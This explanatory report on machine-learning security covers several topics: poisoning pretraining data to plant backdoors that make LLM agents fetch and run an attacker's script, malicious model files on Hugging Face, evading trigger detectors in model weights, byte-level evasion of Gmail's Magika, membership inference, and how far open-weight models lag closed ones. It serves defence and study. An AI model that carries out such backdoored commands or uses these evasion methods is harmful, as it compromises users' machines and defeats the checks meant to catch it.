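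Anthropic also points out that getting any document into the training data is harder for an attacker than supplying the number of documents needed. An attacker who can guarantee that one web page will be included can make that page longer.

### Backdoors that run commands

A more dangerous backdoor has since survived a complete training process. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can later change that script without touching the model.

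One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines.

| Model size | Prompts where the file path worked | Prompts where the rare string worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
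| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command. An agent that produced it in 8% of independent attempts would score about 93%. Still, a heavily used agent may encounter the same trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one attempt to succeed.

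Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. They also did as well as clean models on standard tests, where the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% and its clean counterpart 58.3%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

Hu and colleagues used a large amount of poison, roughly 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the small figures are mostly noise. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters for this kind of backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number mattered when an attacker fine-tuned agents to leak credentials if the system date was in 2026. But when poisoned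 examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor no longer depended on the date, which would make it much easier to notice.

A backdoor triggered by a rare string is less worrying because an attacker who can put that string in front of an agent could put a plain instruction there instead, without poisoning anything months in advance. The backdoor helps only if the agent would ignore the instruction. A backdoor triggered by a file path is a more serious threat because the victim supplies the path. Even so, the attacker has to publish the poisoned documents, wait for a developer to collect them and train on them, and hope that the backdoor survives. This probably suits a patient state better than a criminal who wants money quickly.

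### Malicious files on model-sharing sites

Most documented incidents are cruder. People share public models as files on sites such as Hugging Face, and many of those files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. A computer may run these instructions as soon as it opens the file, so an attacker can take over the machine before anyone uses the model.

heise online's *Hugging Face* describes one such case, called nullifAI, in which tampered models gave attackers remote control of the computers that loaded them. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, the attackers used unusual compression and deliberately damaged files to get past the site's scanner, which Hugging Face then updated.

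The scanners missed another malicious file in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the file, presented as a Qwen2 language model, was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained no weights. A language model with seven billion weights normally takes up many gigabytes, so the size alone should have raised suspicion. People downloaded the file 108 times in three days.

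In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model appeared on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it copied the original's description almost word for word and included a script that stole credentials from Windows computers. A report on longform.social says it reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated, so the damage was probably smaller than they suggest, and popularity is a poor sign of safety. The same month, The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, which hosts add-ons for agents.

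Breaking into the site would be more effective than any of this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models after the July breach. If the intruders had replaced a model, even users who checked the publisher's name would have downloaded the altered copy.

None of the fake or tampered models described here relied on a backdoor in the weights. Attackers may prefer stealing passwords immediately to planting a trigger for later, but a hidden backdoor is also much less likely to be caught and reported.

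### Checking the file

Safe file formats such as safetensors store only numbers and descriptions of them, so opening a file doesn't run any code. Switching to these formats takes very little effort. Switching would have stopped the fake Qwen2 model, but not the fake Privacy Filter, which came with a script for users to run. Safe formats also don't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists only of numbers.

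A digital signature lets users detect altered copies and impostors. The developer computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs the hash with a secret key. Users can check the signature with a matching public key. This protects users only if the developer keeps the secret key safe and users check the signature. Carlini and colleagues found that two face datasets came with hashes but that nearly all the popular download tools ignored them.

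A valid signature shows who published a file, but the file may still be harmful. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the model. Converting a model also means the original signature no longer matches. Many people download smaller versions that others have converted for weaker hardware, and they have to trust whoever did the conversion.

A provenance record lists the data, base model and training steps behind a model. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, users can check these records to find which models to replace. Keeping a record takes some administrative work throughout development, and a dishonest publisher can write a false one.

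### Checking the data

A developer can filter training data, but a small number of harmful documents is hard to find. If 250 documents in a collection of 250 million are poisoned, someone who inspects 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing even one of them. An automatic filter can check every document, but one that catches 99% of poisoned documents still lets through 250 of an attacker's 25,000. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of clean documents, the developer loses about 2.5 million of them.

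The poison may not look suspicious either. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, worked much better than imitation conversations with an agent. With the file-path trigger, the largest model scored 92.7% after training on the prose documents and 3.2% after training on the imitation conversations. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training data. This could remove an odd phrase, but it might well preserve a harmful rule stated in plain English. The developer also has to pay to process every example.

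Vetting sources works better when a trusted original exists. The maintainer of an image list can publish a hash of each image so that users can reject any that have since changed. Six datasets adopted this practice after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But websites often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons, which also changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the images still available, and it would miss any that were already poisoned when the maintainer made the list.

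Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply its moderators' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. A day's delay has almost no effect on developers, though a patient attacker could still make small, plausible changes that no moderator notices. The rest of the web has no trusted original to compare with. A developer can train only on sites it trusts, but the model then learns from less varied text, and choosing the sites is largely guesswork.

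### Looking for triggers

Nobody can test every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences alone. Researchers therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents its findings as groundwork for a practical scanner.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that searches a model's weights for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method could rank a word or word fragment from the trigger first in the whole vocabulary. But an attacker who knew which layers it examined could leave them out of the malicious training and add random noise to hide the gap. The method then found the trigger in none of 16 models, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight with added noise.

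Other methods give only a hint of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor trigger contained the word "deployment". Its method found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An expert might guess the trigger from these phrases, but a busy company probably wouldn't.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a finished model's weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes how to do this by reprogramming dormant neurons, and finds that both AI auditors and simpler statistical checks can identify the edited models without a clean copy for comparison. But all the edited models came from three base models and the same family of attacks, so the checks may do worse against a different method.

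These tests require the weights and some expertise, so customers who only use a model through an API can't run them. A clean result is weak reassurance, because it covers only the kinds of backdoor that the test looks for. If a test finds a backdoor, replacing the model is the safer choice. *Be Kind, Rewrite* states that nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a backdoor that a deployed model learned in fine-tuning.

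### Limiting what the model can do

Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence for agents is to check their actions before they happen. An agent that has no permission to run downloaded scripts can't carry out the planted command, whatever the trigger was. This restriction works even if the owner doesn't know about the backdoor, and it also helps against instructions hidden in web pages and emails.

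Frequent approval requests will annoy users, who may start to approve them without reading. The restriction also can't help when the answer itself is harmful, for example if a backdoored coding assistant puts a subtle security flaw into a program that its user then installs.

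## What changes when the owner publishes the weights

Once an owner publishes a model's weights, there may seem to be no reason left to protect it, because query limits and secure servers are meant to keep the weights secret. Grosse and colleagues apply this reasoning to extraction in their survey, noting that access to the model itself makes the attack unnecessary.

The company with the $2 million model shows how this affects the budget. Its query limits and monitoring cost $80,000 and cut the yearly chance of extraction from 10% to 4%. If the company publishes its own weights, extraction adds nothing to its losses, so L is zero:

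(0.10 − 0.04) × $0 − $80,000 = −$80,000

The company may still lose business to rivals who run its model, but that loss comes from publication, and query limits can't undo it.

Extracting a public model would also produce a worse copy than downloading it. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports extraction attacks on 389 public image classifiers trained by others. For classifiers of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the copies averaged 36.3% accuracy and the originals 73.1%, even though the researchers used half of the original training images as queries.

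The argument is sound, but it applies only to the confidentiality of the published weights. Other threats remain, and publication makes some of them worse.

| Threat | Case for defence after publication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction or theft of the published weights | Lapses | Anyone can download them |
| Theft of versions the owner has not released | Stays | Those weights are still secret |
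| Evasion of a system that runs the model | Grows | Attackers can calculate gradients and practise without the owner noticing |
| Inference about the training data | Grows | Outsiders can make unlimited queries and see exact probabilities |
| Poisoning before release | Grows | The owner can't recall a faulty model |
| Fake or altered copies | Grows | Users get the model from many places |
| Use that breaks the licence | Stays | The owner may still want to prove where a model came from |
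| Attacks on the owner's hosted service | Stays | Accounts, computing time, user data and private instructions are not public |

The table leaves out harm that people do with a model they have downloaded, which these defences were never meant to prevent.

### Defences that work without secrecy

Publishing the weights gives an attacker white-box access, so a defence against evasion has to work even if the attacker knows everything about it. Cryptographers have long designed their systems this way. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, including one that a system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble.

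*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version of the principle, in which security depends only on the choice of key and everything else counts as public knowledge. Claude Shannon expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". Because any secret may leak, a system should have few secrets, and its users should be able to replace them easily.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They accept that a defence may keep a small secret if the owner can easily replace it and attackers can't learn it by querying the system. A defence that adds the same secret numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract it from the one they receive to recover the secret.

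By these standards, a model's weights are a poor secret to base security on. Replacing them requires retraining the model, which can cost tens of millions of dollars, and attackers can learn a good deal about them by querying the model.

Some defences against evasion use a proper key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes one in which attackers may know the whole method except the key, but it does not address attackers with white-box access. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds a key into the network, so that inputs crafted for one copy don't work on a copy with a different key. But anyone who can query a protected copy can still craft inputs for that copy, and giving every cheap device its own key is impractical, according to the paper.

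A key can't protect a public model from the people who download it, because they need the key to run the model. The remaining defences are those that don't depend on keeping the model secret, such as adversarial training, and those outside the model, such as limits on accounts or a person who approves payments. These defences matter most when attackers gain a lot by fooling the model, as they would with one that helps screen email attachments.

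### Gmail's file-type model

Google's Magika is one such model. It identifies a file's type, such as PDF or Windows program, from the file's bytes. Files have no label that software can trust, and older tools rely on patterns that are easy to disturb. *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, describes snippets of JavaScript that the widely used `file` tool labels as plain text unless somebody removes the spaces around an equals sign.

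Gmail uses Magika to help decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive, so a PDF goes to a scanner that specialises in PDFs. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the wrong scanner may examine it and miss the malware.

Google had published Magika's weights, design and code, but not its training data. When Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues examined the system in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Gmail was running the same weights that anyone could download. An attacker could therefore prepare a file to fool Magika without querying Gmail.

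The researchers used the gradient to find the bytes that most affected Magika's output, tried new values for them, kept the best change and repeated. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from its beginning, middle and end. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes fooled it 90% of the time.

Some of those changes would have broken the files, so the researchers then changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. With this restriction, they had to change 13 bytes to reach 90% on seven common formats.

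With Google's permission, the researchers also emailed themselves a malicious PDF, and Gmail delivered it. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, and they had to remove ".pdf" from its name because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. A file without an extension may not open on the victim's computer, although this one opened on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. The 90% figure therefore measures how often Magika makes a mistake, not how much malware would get through Gmail. The study reports no case of a criminal using the attack.

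### How Google made the model private again

Nasr and colleagues looked for a version of the model that Gmail could run privately while the original stayed public. They assumed that attackers would train substitute models, craft files that fooled the substitutes, and hope that the same files would fool Gmail.

| Private version | Result |
|---|---|
| Same design, retrained from a different random start | Changing 10 bytes worked 35% of the time with one substitute, and much more often with several |
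| Reads slightly different parts of the file | Success rose above 90% when the attacker trained enough substitutes |
| Adversarial training | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with protection against 10 changed bytes, and below 90% with protection against 15; larger changes still worked |
| Scrambles the bytes with a secret key | Changing 50 bytes worked 20% of the time, even with 512 substitutes |

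The results for the retrained model suggest that keeping weights private gives limited protection against evasion if an attacker can train a similar model. Models trained for the same task on similar data tend to share weaknesses, even when their weights differ.

Google deployed the version with the secret key. Before passing a file to the model, Gmail scrambles it with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies several rounds to 16-byte blocks of data. The model was trained on bytes scrambled the same way, so it can still classify the file, but an attacker without the key can't tell how changing the file will alter the model's input. One round adds less than a microsecond per file and had little effect on accuracy, while more rounds sharply reduced it.

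The key largely meets the first of Carlini and colleagues' conditions. Google has to retrain the model to change the key, but this is probably practical, since the researchers trained 512 substitutes for a single test. It is less clear how well the defence meets the second condition. An attacker who queries the protected model directly does better than one who relies on substitutes, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries can still get around the defence. An attacker who steals the weights and the key can also do so.

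The 20% figure also depends on limiting the attacker to 50 bytes, a limit that real malware authors have no reason to follow. The researchers found that the model makes mistakes if enough bytes change, even at random.

The defence still seems worth having, even if it prevents only a few attacks on a service as large as Gmail, because it takes almost no resources to run and doesn't inconvenience honest users. Adversarial training is harder to justify. A drop in accuracy of two percentage points would mean 20,000 more mistakes for every million ordinary files Magika checked.

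The new private version also gave Google a reason to worry about extraction and theft again. When Gmail used the public weights, a malware author gained nothing by stealing them because they were free to download. A copy of the private version, with its key, would make the original attack work again. Google therefore has good reason to protect the model in Gmail, even though it can leave the public Magika unguarded.

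Nasr and colleagues argue that publishing Magika also had a security benefit, because it let researchers study a real system and develop a better defence. This is plausible, but their own study is weak evidence for it, because they worked at Google and could probably have studied the model even if it had been private.

### What a public model reveals about its training data

A public model's training data may still be private, and the weights can reveal some of it. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on records of its HIV patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has HIV.

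Membership inference exploits models' tendency to do better on examples they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method, which Shokri and colleagues introduced. The attacker trains several "shadow" models to imitate the target, some with a particular record and some without it. The attacker compares their outputs to learn how a model behaves when it has seen the record, then checks whether the target behaves the same way.

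Researchers usually report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

An attacker learns very little about most people from an attack with an AUC of 0.6. Suppose the attack flags 60% of the people in the training data and 40% of those outside it. If 1,000 of 100,000 people were in the data, the attack flags 600 of them and 39,600 others, so only about one in 67 of the people it flags was in the data. However, the AUC is an average, and an attack with a low AUC may still clearly identify a few unusual records.

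Zhang and colleagues measured the risk on public image classifiers, using a database of 910 models they collected. The better attacks had an average AUC of about 0.565 on models trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet models generally stayed below 0.6. But the AUC was above 0.8 for almost all the models that distinguish 200 species of birds.

The main reason for the difference was overfitting, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. A model with a large gap has learned details that apply only to its training examples, so it responds differently to those examples than to new ones. An owner can measure this gap before release with almost no effort. The gap is an imperfect guide, since the ImageNet models leaked less than their overfitting would suggest, perhaps because their training data was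 so large and varied.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had some of the training data, which makes the attack easier than it would often be in practice. Even so, their results were lower than those of many earlier studies that used the same image collections. The earlier researchers had trained their own target models, which were often less accurate and more overfitted than the models people publish.

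### Language models and private records

Membership inference is harder against large language models, which are typically trained only once on each of a vast number of documents. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that existing attacks on pretraining data did no better than guessing under rigorous tests.

A newer test found a slightly stronger signal. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developer publishes the training data as well as the weights. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of these, Zlib, compares how well the model predicts a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it.

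The results behind that average vary widely by kind of data. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. Zlib's AUC for the largest model was 0.85 on data from the middle stage of training, which included these problems, but only 0.61 on data from the first stage.

If all the training texts in a test date from before 2017 and all the others from after 2023, an attack can score well by recognising the date. Shi and colleagues therefore matched the two groups by vocabulary, and by quality and date where they could. A simple classifier that used only the texts, not the language model, scored 0.50, no better than chance. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, the attacks' AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42. A high score from a test without such controls may therefore be weak evidence of a privacy risk.

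It can also be unclear what counts as being in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one in it. A lightly reworded record may also contain the same sensitive information without matching the original. An owner who finds that attacks can't detect an exact record therefore has not shown that the sensitive information in it is safe.

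Publishing a model's weights is riskier when the model was fine-tuned on private records. *Beyond Data Privacy* reports that membership inference is much more effective against fine-tuned models, and these are also the models most likely to contain information worth protecting. Learning that a public web page was in a developer's training data rarely harms anyone. But a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on patients' letters and publishes the weights could expose its patients, who would suffer most of the harm.

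A hospital that offered the model only through an API could hide the model's probabilities, limit queries or withdraw access. Publication removes these options and allows attacks that need the weights, such as attribute inference. The hospital therefore has to protect its patients before release. It can remove sensitive records from the training data or use differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the weights. Either can make the model less accurate. If neither reduces the risk enough, the hospital should keep the weights private.

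If the hospital had been free to publish the letters themselves, membership inference would reveal nothing new. OLMo's developer is in this position because anyone can look up its models' training data.

### Genuine copies and marks of origin

People who download a public model need to know that they have the version its developer released. Secrecy can't assure them of this, but the developer can easily add a digital signature that lets them check. Copying public weights does no harm, but the developer still has to control who can change the official files, because an intruder who replaced the weights could harm everyone who downloads them afterwards.

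Publishing the weights also strengthens the case for preventing poisoning. A developer that finds a backdoor in a model running only on its own servers can switch every user to a clean version at once. After publication, the developer can release a corrected model and warn users, but the warning won't reach all of them.

Users can test a model for backdoors, but the results may mislead them. Zhang and colleagues ran three detectors on public image classifiers that they assumed were clean. One detector, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that would push every image into a given category. It flags the model as backdoored if one category needs an unusually small pattern. It wrongly flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the house-number models.

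If one in 1,000 public models had a backdoor, a detector with the higher error rate would raise about 209 false alarms for every backdoor it could find. The other two detectors, STRIP and NEO, raised none in the test. The test did not measure how many real backdoors any of the detectors would catch, so it doesn't show that STRIP and NEO are better overall.

Watermarks and fingerprints may remain useful after the weights are public because they can help a developer show that somebody has broken its terms of use. A developer might let researchers use its weights for free but charge companies, or require anyone who builds on the model to give credit. Disputes about origin can also arise when nobody has stolen anything, as when the developers of Llama3-V presented another team's public model as their own.

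Watermarking a model is worthwhile only if the owner would act on the evidence. A developer who lets people use, change and sell the model without credit has little to enforce. Publishing the weights also makes a watermark easier to attack, because anyone can retrain the model and check whether the watermark is gone. Even if it survives, the owner may be unable to enforce the licence against someone who never agreed to it.

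### The hosted service

Many developers publish a model and also sell access to a copy on their own servers. The weights are public, but customers' conversations, passwords and payment details are not. The service may also have private instructions that tell the model how to behave, or tools that connect it to other systems.

Attackers may want free use of the service even though they could download the model. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so a stolen account can be worth more than the weights. A flood of requests can also make the service too slow for paying customers.

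Some defences therefore remain worth having for a new reason. Suppose the company with the $2 million model publishes its weights but keeps selling access, and stolen accounts use up $150,000 of computing a year. If its query monitoring prevents two-thirds of this, it saves $100,000 and costs $80,000, so it is still worth keeping. The company should now set up the monitoring to look for stolen accounts and sudden bursts of use. It can drop checks that only detect extraction, and measures such as rounding probabilities, which make the service less useful to honest customers.

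### When weights are only partly public

After a leak, whether a model's weights are effectively public depends on who has a copy. If they are on a public download site, as LLaMA's soon were, query limits no longer stop anyone willing to use leaked weights. If one foreign government has stolen them and kept them to itself, a competitor still can't download them. The company still has most of its $2 million to protect from that competitor, and good reason to keep its defences against extraction.

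An attacker needs only one copy of the weights to craft inputs that evade the model, so an owner who suspects a leak should assume that attackers have white-box access, even if the weights never appear in public. Retraining may not help much, because files crafted to evade one version of Magika often evaded another.

A reputable company may refuse to use leaked weights for legal reasons, and might try distillation instead. Extraction would then still cause some loss, though less than before the leak.

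A restrictive licence on published weights does nothing to stop a criminal from using them to craft inputs that fool the model, so for evasion the model is effectively public. The licence may deter a law-abiding competitor from building a product with the weights. If it forbids commercial use, that competitor has some reason to copy the model through the hosted service instead, although the terms of the service may forbid this too. The owner should still expect much less benefit from defences against extraction than if the weights were secret, because less scrupulous competitors will download them.

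If an owner publishes only the model's design, the weights are still secret, so defences against extraction and theft still serve a purpose. But knowing the design helps an attacker train substitute models, and it helps more if the owner has also published a model closely related to the private one.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the case where an owner keeps a large model on a server and puts a smaller version on users' phones. They define the "vulnerability increase" as the attacker's chance of fooling the server's model with access to the small version, minus the chance without it. If the attacker would succeed 30% of the time without the small model and 80% with it, the increase is 50 percentage points. If attackers can already fool the server's model almost every time, publishing the small version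 can raise their success rate only slightly.

In tests on 19 pairs of image classifiers, each a large model and a shrunken version of it, inputs crafted on the small model fooled the large one, in the worst case, as often as inputs crafted on the large model itself. When the attacker also queried the server, having the small model cut the queries needed by a factor of 10 to 100. The danger was greatest when the two models were most alike, as they tended to be when the owner used a shrinking method that took little compute.

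An owner could avoid the problem by building the small model from scratch, with different data and a different design. Attackers could have built such a model themselves, so releasing it would give them no advantage. But the owner would have to maintain two training processes, and the small model would probably be less accurate.

Hong and colleagues propose a remedy that takes fewer resources: retraining the small model so that its gradients point in different directions from the large one's. According to the paper's introduction, this made crafted inputs 50% to 80% less likely to transfer. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on Magika, it hardly affected accuracy and helped against an attacker who had only the released model. An attacker who trained more models in the same way regained much of the lost success. The remedy may be enough for a photo app that few people want to fool, but an abuse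 filter that faces determined attackers every day needs something stronger.

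## Private models when a similar model is public

An owner can keep a model's weights secret while competitors publish models that are almost as good. A thief then gains less by stealing the private model, because a similar one is free to download. But someone who wants to fool the private model can try out attacks on the public one first.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *D-ADD* that attackers don't need to extract a model if they have enough data like its training data to train their own. They suggest that this data may be the most important thing for an owner to protect. For example, if a company protects its classifier's answers but sells its labelled images, an attacker can more easily train a model on those images than extract the classifier.

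### How far behind public models are

The best public model is usually somewhat worse than the best private one. Researchers express the difference as a lag, the time since a private model first reached the best public model's current score.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. In May 2026, its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported that the best public models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The scores are imprecise. The range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, is wide enough to include GPT-5.5, one of the best closed models of the time, though some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put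 the average lag at three months, but the difference is too small to establish a trend.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and looked at individual releases. Several leading public models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best public model in early December, was 64 days behind when it was released in November. Its lag then grew by a day every day, reaching 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American public model, was 175 days behind on release, which is the lag that matters to a company that won't use Chinese models.

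An owner mostly wants to know how long a new model will stay ahead of public ones. By Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 led the public models for about 64 days, and its predecessor, Fable 5, led them for at most 148 days.

The lag tends to be longer for hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI used two kinds of test:

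- On 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, Zhipu's public GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.
- In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. A model may also have stalled because it couldn't sustain a long plan, not because it lacked hacking skill.

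Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later figure for GLM-5.3, based on Epoch's own cyber index. The tests differ, so this doesn't mean the lag has grown. A joint British and American assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder reports that one test used 41 flaws from the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and that Kimi K3 failed the hardest levels.

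### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a developer earns an extra $5 million a month because its model is better than any public one, and a public model catches up after four months. Keeping the weights secret is then worth at most $20 million in revenue. A theft on the day of release could cost the developer all of that, but a theft three months later could cost it only $5 million.

The limit changes with the lag. The last lag below is an estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of how far Chinese models might fall behind. The other lags come from the sources named. The $5 million a month is invented.

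| Lag | Length | Most that secrecy could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 64 days | $10.5 million |
| Average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | $20 million |
| Amazon Ergo at release (Raschka) | 175 days | $29 million |
| Possible future lag (Tom's Hardware) | 9 months | $45 million |

If better security lowers the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%, it prevents an expected loss of at most $600,000 for a $20 million lead. The $40 million upgrade from SL2 to SL3 in the earlier example would pay for itself commercially only if the lead were worth more than $333 million a month.

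This assumes a single theft. An intruder who stays in the developer's systems could take each new model. If the developer always has a model ahead of the public ones, it could lose $5 million every month, or $60 million a year. A thief who takes a model before its release could also get a head start longer than these lags, which are measured from the day customers could first use the closed model.

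However, the lead may lose value before a public model fully catches up. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, the research firm RedMonk argues that customers need a model that is good enough for practical work, not necessarily the best one, and thinks public models reached that point between April and July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, similarly judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. These are analysts' opinions, but if they are right, many customers have little reason to pay extra for the best model. If that model were stolen, its owner would mainly lose the customers who still had reason to pay extra.

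### When the lag misleads

The lag may partly depend on distillation. The nine-month estimate assumes that American developers keep tightening their defences against distillation and that Chinese developers lose access to rented chips. If defences do lengthen the lag, an owner who drops them because the lag is short could shorten it further. In the example, lengthening the lag from four months to nine is worth $25 million, but the estimate doesn't separate the effect of tighter defences from that of losing the chips.

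An average can also hide large differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test using 60 photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, on which public models were about seven months behind private ones. All these figures cover general-purpose models. A fraud detector trained on a bank's own customers' transactions may have no public equivalent, so the bank can't assume that a thief has an alternative.

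A law-abiding competitor may be unable to use a comparable public model because of the model's licence. @IT reports that Alibaba published a model with 2.4 trillion weights under a licence that restricts commercial use.

A few months can matter far more if the model has dangerous abilities. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If defenders need three months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, a four-month lag gives them enough time, but they have almost none if a thief takes the weights in the first week. The $20 million limit leaves out this harm because it falls on the public. Future lags may also differ from past ones, so it's uncertain how much time defenders will have. AISI saw unusually large jumps in the hacking ability of two closed models in April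 2026, and says its results don't predict whether public models will make similar jumps.

### Practising on a public model

A phisher can download a public logo detector, craft a page that fools it, and then try the page on a company's private detector. This works because an input that fools one model tends to fool another, which is called transfer.

The earlier spam filter, with its 1,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, shows why. An attacker who knew the weights could lower an email's score by 1 by changing each feature by 0.1. Suppose the attacker has only a stand-in model, and 900 of its weights have the same sign as the filter's. Then 900 of the changes lower the score and 100 raise it:

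(900 − 100) × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.8

An email that scored 0.7 still gets through. If only 800 signs match, the score falls by 0.6, so the filter blocks that email but would let through one that scored 0.5. If 500 match, as they would by chance, the changes cancel out.

Two filters trained separately will usually match on far more than half the signs, because they learn from similar emails which words suggest spam. For neural networks, how well an attack transfers depends on how closely the two models' gradients point in the same direction. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study that found simpler models to be better stand-ins because their gradients are more stable and closer to the target's. The 2023 paper's own results did not support this, and no network design was clearly the best stand-in.

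Alecci and colleagues mainly studied how much less well attacks transfer when the attacker guesses wrong about the target. They fine-tuned 72 image classifiers to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. The classifiers differed in the source of their images (Google or Bing), their network design (one of three), and the balance of classes in their training data, where the smaller class made up as little as a fifth of the examples. The researchers used each classifier to craft attack inputs, then tried them on all the classifiers for the same task. They ran almost 13,000 tests, including some with simpler image changes.

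The attacks weakened most when the stand-in and the target had different network designs. Most then barely worked, and crude changes such as covering part of the picture with a black square sometimes worked better. One attack, designed to transfer between models, usually beat the others. On the classifiers that told men from women, it succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and differing conditions.

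Differences in class balance could also severely weaken an attack, depending on its direction. When one class was rare in the target's training data, attackers could easily make the target mistake that class for the common one, but found the reverse very hard. This is a worry for malware detectors, because malware is often the rare class. A different source of pictures seems to have mattered less, since attacks still worked fairly well across sources if the models' designs matched.

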